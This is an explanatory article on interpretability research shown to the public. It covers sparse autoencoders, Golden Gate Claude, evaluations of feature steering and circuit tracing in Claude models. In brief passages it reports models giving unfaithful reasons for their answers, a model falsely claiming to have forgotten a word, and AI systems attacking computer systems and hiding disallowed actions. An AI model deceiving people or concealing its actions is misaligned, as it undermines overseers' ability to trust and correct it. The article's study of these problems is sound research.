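# Public interpretability demonstrations and their effect on policy and public understanding

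## What is interpretability, and why show it to the public?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behavior by examining its internal workings. Most results that have reached newspapers come from one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network. Since 2023, AI companies have shown this work to the public as well as to other researchers. Many of the best-known cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It publishes plain-language articles alongside its papers, and for a day in May 2024 it let people talk to Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in response to almost any question.

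### Why the builders do not know how a model works

A language model takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next, using ordinary arithmetic on numbers called parameters. There can be hundreds of billions of them, according to *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, a May 2024 article in Scientific American. Programmers don't write these numbers. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It gives the model a passage, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the model's structure, the training data and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but they don't decide what any particular parameter ends up doing.

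Anthropic wrote in a 2023 post that its researchers know the exact math of a trained network, down to the simple arithmetic of each neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer), but do not know why that arithmetic produces the behavior they see. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who used to work at Google, contrasted this with conventional software in Scientific American. If a website drops in Google's search rankings, someone at Google will have a good idea why. Bau said that nobody, including the builders, has that kind of understanding of current AI.

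In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems are grown more than they are built, a phrase he borrowed from a co-founder, Chris Olah. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research making the same comparison in their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. This is why a model is usually described as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings nobody understands.

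*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, separates behavioral study, which works from pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the internal computations that produce the outputs. Behavioral study can reveal a lot about a model, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably solve this problem. In an experiment that Scientific American described, Sam Bowman and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. The models then usually picked A on the next question too, whether or not it was correct. They almost never gave the pattern as their reason and instead offered some other argument for the answer.

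### One question, from activations to circuits

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Reasoning to the answer, Austin, requires the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. This example, from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is simple enough to introduce the field's basic terms.

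As the model processes the question, each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with every input. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers link to a concept. The Dallas question activates a Texas feature, a pattern that is strong when Texas is relevant, even though nobody has typed the word.

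A single neuron in a language model can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. This can work because few concepts matter at any one moment; a question about Dallas, for example, seldom involves Korean.

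A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. If x is the list of activations at one point in the text, the autoencoder learns to rewrite it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mix of neurons, and together the directions form the dictionary. Each f is zero or a positive number that measures the strength of that feature in this text, and b is a constant offset. Training minimizes the squared error between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty, which is the sum of the f's times a chosen weight. The penalty pushes nearly every f to zero. Ideally, the Dallas question would produce a modest number of nonzero f's, including those for Texas and capital cities. A person or another model has to supply these labels by looking at the texts on which each feature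 is strongest and working out what they have in common.

Bricken and colleagues used a network with a single layer and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features for its 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied one layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, using dictionaries of up to about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active across a sample of 10 million tokens. Amodei later wrote of finding over 30 million features in this model, but the paper's figures imply that only about 12 million were ever active in that sample.

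Steering means changing a model's behavior by raising or lowering chosen activations while it runs. In the Dallas case, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas pattern with a California one without changing the question, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that carry out part of a computation. Here, roughly, the pattern for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with the request for a capital to activate the one for Austin. Researchers draw such chains as attribution graphs, which show which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

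Not everybody accepts the account of neurons behind this toolkit. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in current models have one main job. On this view, a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to the two. A 2026 news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, collected the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. If Cammarata is right, researchers could look for a neuron that represents Texas directly, without training a second network, though they would still have to show what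 that neuron does.

### Four meanings of "we understand the model"

A claim to understand a model can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the next. Applied to Dallas, they are:

1. Finding: researchers can point to a pattern inside the model that goes with a concept. A Texas feature is active on the Dallas question.
2. Changing: altering that pattern alters the behavior. With California in place of Texas, the model answers Sacramento.
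3. Following: researchers can trace a whole computation from input to output. They can account for every step that led to "Austin," including any route that bypasses Texas.
4. Predicting: researchers can use what they know of the internals to say in advance what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

Finding a feature relies on a correlation between the feature and a concept, which can be tested in two directions. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that when a feature is active, the concept is reliably present in the text. They had more difficulty measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because an inactive deception feature offers little reassurance if nobody knows how many cases it misses. The team also warned against reading much into the existence of such a feature, since knowing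 about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

A pattern may also track a computation without taking part in it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a pattern to a scoreboard, which follows a game but doesn't affect it. Researchers can rule this out by intervening to change the pattern, rather than only finding it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts the field's questions in a similar way, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal evidence: association, intervention and counterfactual.

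Still, a successful intervention does not prove that researchers have found the one place where a model stores a fact. Bau's group had a method for locating the parts of a network that are crucial to a given answer. According to Scientific American, Peter Hase, a computer scientist at Anthropic, found that editing layers the method had not identified could also change the answer.

Following a computation from end to end is much harder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence in narrow behaviors, such as completing "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary." The review describes a substantial gap between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, and explaining reasoning or deception in the most capable models. Anthropic's Dallas example is a clear case of changing a computation but only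 a partial case of following one. Anthropic says that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, and that some of what the method does show may be an artifact of the tool.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from many laboratories, defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. The Dallas experiment is a very small beginning if understanding requires prediction. If practical control is enough, a team that can reliably steer a model already understands it, at least for that purpose. Two people can therefore watch the same demonstration, agree on the facts, and disagree about whether it shows understanding.

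The four are only loosely ordered. A good tester may predict a model's behavior with no knowledge of its internals, and that would not count as interpretability. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), which draws on neuroscience, proposes a similar order with finer steps: first whether a model uses the information it represents, then the causal role of each part, then how the parts are organized.

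### The forms a public demonstration takes

A release usually centers on a technical paper, often accompanied by a plain-language post. The paper itself can be accessible to the public. Bricken and colleagues, for example, published theirs as a web page where readers can browse the features. Other releases let people try something themselves, as Golden Gate Claude did, or provide tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code for making attribution graphs and a website where visitors can make their own.

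In July 2026 Anthropic combined nearly all of this in one release, which included a paper, a post, code, an interactive demo and invited commentary from outside experts. Like the Dallas example, it featured a simple question, in this case how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant," the answer changed from 8 to 6. Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the demo, takes lay visitors through the same question, but its worked example uses Qwen, a model whose parameters anyone can download, rather than Claude. The 2025 tools also run on open models. Golden Gate Claude was unusual in giving the public an altered version of a commercial model.

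Fortune (2025) ran a story on the circuit-tracing work the day Anthropic released it, with comments from Josh Batson, one of the researchers. One of Batson's quotations, about a calculation that Claude claimed to have run, matches a sentence in Anthropic's post almost word for word, so the coverage seems to have included prepared text.

### Why companies and researchers do it

Recruiting is the easiest motive to document. Anthropic's post on tracing thoughts and Amodei's appeal to neuroscientists to consider the field both end with job openings. Amodei also wanted more spending on interpretability in general, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it.

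Another stated reason is to invite scrutiny. Anthropic said it released its circuit tools so that the broader community could study what goes on inside language models. It also asked for criticism of its July 2026 paper before publication. The commentators included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote theirs over several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on an open model. The paper received more public checking than most corporate research does, although Anthropic chose the people who did it.

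Some of the publicity is meant to educate. Amodei wrote that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn how little AI developers understand their own systems, and that they are right to be. By late 2026, the need to educate the public had become more pressing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and cited a growing need for "legible public communication" about the causes.

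Developers also have commercial and reputational reasons to show interpretability to the public. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for business customers, starts from the premise that nobody understands how large language models work. It then suggests that interpretability could provide better control and an audit trail for regulated industries such as finance, using Golden Gate Claude as the illustration. Amodei wrote openly of seeking a commercial advantage from interpretability, and advised competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability too.

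At the Council on Foreign Relations, however, Amodei said Anthropic's early investment in the field had little or no commercial value. The two statements are compatible, since this one is about the past and the other is about the future. But Amodei offered the early spending as proof of the company's commitment to safety, and research that earns no money can still do a lot for a company's reputation. Attention can also bring business to a smaller firm. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

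### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

Interpretability researchers at first publicly hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but two leading teams have since turned to more immediate goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

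- October 4, 2023: Anthropic's one-layer-model paper
- May 21, 2024: the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, with Golden Gate Claude the same month
- January 2025: the many-laboratory review of open problems
- March 27, 2025: Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers
- April 2025: Amodei's essay
- May 29, 2025: the open circuit-tracing tools
- December 1, 2025: Google DeepMind's change of strategy
- July 6, 2026: Anthropic's global workspace paper
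- October 15, 2026: Cammarata's essay
- December 3, 2026: Anthropic's change of priorities

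## What did Golden Gate Claude demonstrate?

On May 21, 2024, Templeton and colleagues published their paper on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and newspapers covered it. Two days later, Anthropic put an altered version of the same model on its website. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to it by clicking a Golden Gate logo.

Golden Gate Claude brought the bridge into its answers while still recognizably trying to answer the question. In typical examples from Anthropic's announcement, it recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison, who called the model "absurdly fun and weird" in a blog post titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate," in honor of the bird's orange color and suspension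 cables. Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring the chocolate over the bridge and letting it air dry, so that pedestrians could still walk along it.

Anthropic wanted people to see the impact that interpretability work can have. It said that being able to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. The company called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and it ruled out two more familiar explanations for the behavior. Nobody had told Claude to pretend to be a bridge, either in the conversation or in a system prompt (text that a company adds to every conversation), and Anthropic had not fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new examples.

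### How to make a chatbot fixate on a bridge

The researchers recorded activations halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They took them from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They then trained three sparse autoencoders on these activations, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. For each token, an autoencoder computes the strength of every feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. It then approximates the activations x as b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ, where each f is a feature's strength, each d is that feature's direction, and b is a constant vector. The difference between x and this sum is the error, which may account for up to 35% of the variance in x.

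The team mainly found particular features by running a relevant phrase through the model and seeing which features became most active. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, which responds to the bridge itself, was the most active on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge." The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate," the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

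The researchers then checked how well the label fit the feature. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 examples matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and gave the strong activations high scores. The feature was also the most active one on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

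To steer the model, the researchers clamped the feature, which means they held its strength at a chosen value c whatever the text was about. They left the other features and the error alone and passed the result to the remaining layers. If the bridge is feature k, the new activations are

x′ = x + (c − fₖ)dₖ

Clamping a feature amounts to adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, because everything else cancels out. It doesn't change the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to capture, which helps explain why the method can work with such an incomplete dictionary.

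Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the layer has only two activations, and that a request for a pretzel recipe sets them to (3.2, −0.1). The dictionary has a food feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 3, and a bridge feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0. If b is zero, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0.2, −0.1). Say the bridge feature never exceeds 0.5 on ordinary text. Clamping it to ten times that maximum means c = 5, and

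x′ = (3.2, −0.1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 3.9)

The food component remains, but the bridge component is now far stronger than any ordinary text would make it. If the user had already mentioned the bridge, giving the feature a strength of 0.5, the researchers would have added only 4.5 times the direction to reach 5.

Templeton and colleagues reported clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, at which point the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic did not give a figure for the public version in its announcement. In the paper's experiments, the clamp applied at every token, including those in the user's message. Interesting results usually required values outside the range the team had observed in its training text. The researchers suspected this was because they were changing only one feature, which would normally be active along with several related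 ones. The four runners-up for "Bridge" fit that explanation. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

### Finding and changing, but not following

The clamping experiment showed that the bridge feature can cause the model to talk about the bridge. Without that experiment, nobody could have ruled out that the feature only tracked the topic without affecting the model's output. If a model starts mentioning suspension cables in reply to a question about pelicans, and only the strength of one feature was changed, then that change caused the mention. The experiment was also a modest test of the feature's label, which the researchers had chosen by looking at texts where the feature was active. The label was a correct guide to what the model would talk about when they turned the feature up in conversations where it would normally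 be inactive.

Golden Gate Claude did not show how an active bridge feature leads the model to write a particular sentence. Clamping the feature also put the model in a state it would almost never reach on its own, so the demonstration shows what the feature can do when strongly amplified but is weaker evidence of its role in ordinary conversation.

Another experiment in the paper is more informative because it gives some evidence about a feature's ordinary use as well as the effect of forcing it on. The feature was active on the names of programming functions that add numbers. When Templeton and colleagues showed the model a short program that multiplied 1 by 2, it correctly gave the output as 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum. The same feature was among the ten that contributed most when the model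 worked through code that did add.

Neither example shows how many other features would work equally well. The researchers chose the bridge and three companions because they were straightforward to interpret, and said they were not representative. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average, but this comparison tested whether a written description could predict when a feature would be active. A feature can pass that test and still have no useful effect when turned up.

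The demo also required users to trust Anthropic in a way the paper did not. A visitor to claude.ai could not tell a clamped feature from a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge. Chatting with the model made the result vivid, but the evidence for Anthropic's explanation was in the paper, which tested the feature's label and compared outputs with and without the clamp.

### The paper's own cautions

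Anthropic ended its announcement by saying that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity and deception, and that with further research they could help make models safer. In one such example from the paper, the researchers told the model to forget a word. The model claimed to have forgotten it, which a model of this type cannot do. After the researchers clamped a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

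Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. Finding a deception feature does not show that a model deceives anyone, since the training text contains many stories of betrayal and it would be odd if a capable model had no internal representation of deception. They were more interested in when such a feature becomes active.

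A feature's activation can be hard to interpret. When the researchers asked the model about itself, the active features included some for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity. They offered a benign explanation, which is that a model might use a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its training has made it harmless.

The dictionary was also far from complete. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. The team estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working features. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all with their current methods would take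 much more computing power than training Claude had.

The researchers hoped that the autoencoder's features would correspond to the model's real concepts, but they had no direct way to check. The problem remains. In an abstract added to a version of the paper posted in May 2026, they listed among the work's significant limitations the lack of rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The paper also had critics at the time, including the safety researcher Stephen Casper, who criticized it for not showing that the method beat existing tools at practical tasks.

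### Twenty-nine features under test

Five months after the demo, Anthropic's researchers measured steering more systematically in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, for *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They chose 29 features, mostly related to social bias and politics, and adjusted each one while the model took multiple-choice tests. MMLU measured knowledge of many academic subjects, PubMedQA measured knowledge of medical research, and the other tests measured social bias and political opinions.

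The researchers tried steering factors from −20 to 20. The model's knowledge scores held fairly steady between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. To the team's surprise, the safe range was about the same for all 29 features. The researchers referred readers to the original paper for details of the method, so the factors are probably multiples of each feature's maximum activation, as in that paper. If so, the original paper's setting of 10 for the bridge feature was well outside the range in which the model kept its abilities. This didn't matter for a lighthearted demonstration, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use steering in a product.

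Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave an example of the decline in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model gave several endings, using both "he" and "she." At a steering factor of 5, it chose "she" and added a comment about nursing being a historically female profession. At 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled in broken English about women in elementary teaching.

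Even within the safe range, the effects could be hard to predict. Moving the same gender feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest that it would make the model more careful. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

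Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active need not match the behavior it produces. This limits how far anyone can generalize from Golden Gate Claude, where the two matched almost perfectly. It also complicates the phrase "precise, surgical change." The change was precise in that it moved the activations along a single direction, but its effects spread through all the later layers and, for the features in this study, often reached topics that nobody had meant to affect.

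More encouragingly, turning up a feature for multiple perspectives and balance to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with little loss of accuracy on the bias test. The researchers were cautious about all of these results because they had tested 29 features out of millions and the multiple-choice scores were noisy. They concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

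### Would a prompt have done the job?

Anyone can get a chatbot to talk about a bridge by asking it to, and the 2024 paper did not settle whether steering is any better than asking. Templeton and colleagues said that they wanted to establish the causal effect of features, and had not rigorously compared feature steering with other ways of steering. They ran a small comparison with a simpler technique, which subtracts the model's activations on contrasting examples from its activations on one or two examples of a concept. Only feature steering worked in five of the seven cases, and the two methods worked about equally well in the other two. However, feature steering had already succeeded in all seven cases, and the researchers acknowledged that the simpler technique might do as well or better with more examples.

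In an appendix to the October study, Durmus and colleagues also tested prompting by telling the model to adopt various opinions about abortion. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from about 13% to 83% depending on the prompt, so the prompts clearly worked. But they also affected answers about immigration, where the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from about 16% to 51%. Prompting can therefore have unintended effects, as steering can. Durmus and colleagues did not say which method was better.

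A much larger comparison appeared in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a published set of sparse autoencoders for them. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

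score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This is a sensible rule for the purpose, since a model that chants the name of a bridge has included the concept but is no use to anyone. These were the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Put an instruction before the user's request | 0.894 |
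| LoReFT | Fine-tune a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tune a small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction from labeled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Add a multiple of a feature's direction | 0.165 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, which was wider still on the larger model. Difference in means is essentially the simple technique that had performed worse than features in the 2024 paper. With 144 labeled examples for each concept, it outperformed them, much as Templeton and colleagues had said it might.

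The benchmark puts autoencoders at a disadvantage in some ways. Prompting has a built-in advantage because these models were extensively trained to follow instructions. The feature labels came from an automated system that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged, tends to describe individual words and miss broader concepts, so some features may have failed because their labels were wrong. But for most of these concepts, finding a good detector did not give the researchers a good way to change the model's behavior. When they used labeled examples to select the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

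Later papers narrowed the gap, mostly by choosing features differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that most of the gap closes if researchers pick features by their influence on the model's output. People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but those texts were of little help in predicting whether the feature would steer well.

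Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a similar improvement in a different way. They matched features to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball," and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Using the same clamping method as the 2024 paper, they came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, although prompting still scored higher. Their result fits awkwardly with the previous one, since they found that screening features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference. Part of the improvement may also come from easier material, because they kept only the best 50 matches between features and tags, for fairly common topics, and prompting's score also rose on those topics.

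Features still vary a lot in how they respond to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining similar features than from relying on those with the best statistical scores, which again suggests that a concept is often spread over several features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly each feature must be pushed, based on how close its direction is to those of its neighbors. The predictions were better than chance but far from reliable. In one model, they gave some indication of whether a feature would respond at all, but could not rank the ones that did. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may have been unusually easy to steer, and outsiders cannot check how typical it was because Claude 3 Sonnet's parameters are not public.

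None of this undermines the causal claim behind Golden Gate Claude. A prompt can produce more fluent talk about a bridge, but it doesn't identify anything inside the model. The comparisons do weaken the hope that turning features up and down would soon be a practical way to control a chatbot. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend the technique, call it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it is more useful to researchers checking a feature's label than to companies running a product.

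## What did the circuit-tracing papers explain, and what did they leave out?

Golden Gate Claude showed that one feature can change what a model writes, but an ordinary answer depends on many features at once. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on how features work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for drawing attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Anthropic's public post, released the same day, presented the most striking examples in plain language.

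### How to trace one answer

A language model alternates between attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for example from "Dallas" to the last word of a question, and MLPs process the information at each position. The autoencoders behind Golden Gate Claude broke down the activations at a single point in the network. This can show what the model represents there, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a different kind of network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs.

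Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and helps to predict the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the strengths of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) is a learned table of weights and JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from the features at that layer and every earlier one:

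ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The D's are also learned weights. The transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce the MLPs' output. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder to make what they call a replacement model. When they tested one on a small 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the score is for fairly hard cases. It is also little evidence of how closely a replacement model would match Haiku, for which the transcoder was less accurate, with a normalized error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

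Ameisen and colleagues also tried using the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found that transcoder features did better on every measure. This is some evidence against Cammarata's later argument that neurons are clean enough to study directly, although the researchers expected graphs made from neurons to yield plenty of insights too.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add a fixed correction, called an error node, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. These changes guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach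 the answer in the same way.

With the corrections and attention patterns fixed, one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them. For example, a Texas feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has an influence of 3. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 2 and an error node contributes −0.5, the Austin feature receives 4.5 in total, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

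Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs and scale each feature's inputs so that they sum to 1. In the example, Texas supplies 3/5.5, or about 55%, of the input to the Austin feature. If Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas counts for 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. If A is the table of all the direct shares, the total over paths of every length is

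B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the features and other nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but about one connection in 500. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so a person labels them and groups those with similar roles. The tidy diagrams in the papers show these hand-made groups.

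The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers raised or lowered a group of features in that model and checked whether other features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. Their procedure nearly guaranteed that the direct effects would match the graph, so the real tests were the indirect effects and the changes to the answer. The researchers typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond their usual strengths to change the answer.

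### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" separately activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate features that promote the word "Austin," and both also directly make that answer more likely.

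Lindsey and colleagues tested the two branches by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital," and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital," the model no longer answered with a capital.

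To change the answer to "Sacramento," the researchers first needed a set of California features, which they found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. This produced a matching graph. They made similar swaps with other places. Places other than US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a state.

These tests are good evidence that Haiku represents the state internally and uses it to choose the answer. But the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, and concluded that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. Swapping Texas for California doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because a strong enough intervention could override it.

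The shortcut is missing from the public post, where Anthropic wrote that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response." This simplifies the paper's finding by omitting the less impressive half. The diagram also leaves out some odd details. One of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has no obvious bearing on this question. Another lowers the probability of "Austin" just when that is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are not sure.

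### Rhyme planning

Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line of a couplet, although the researchers had expected it to choose one only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two, where features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit."

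When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit." When they added a feature for "green," it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at other positions did not affect the last word. The planned word also helped to produce "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing it led to a different phrase there.

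Unlike most of the case studies, the one on poetry included a test on a sample of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This supports calling the mechanism planning, in the limited sense that a candidate for the last word is active in advance and affects the words before it. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

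### Mental addition

Haiku uses parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another route finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

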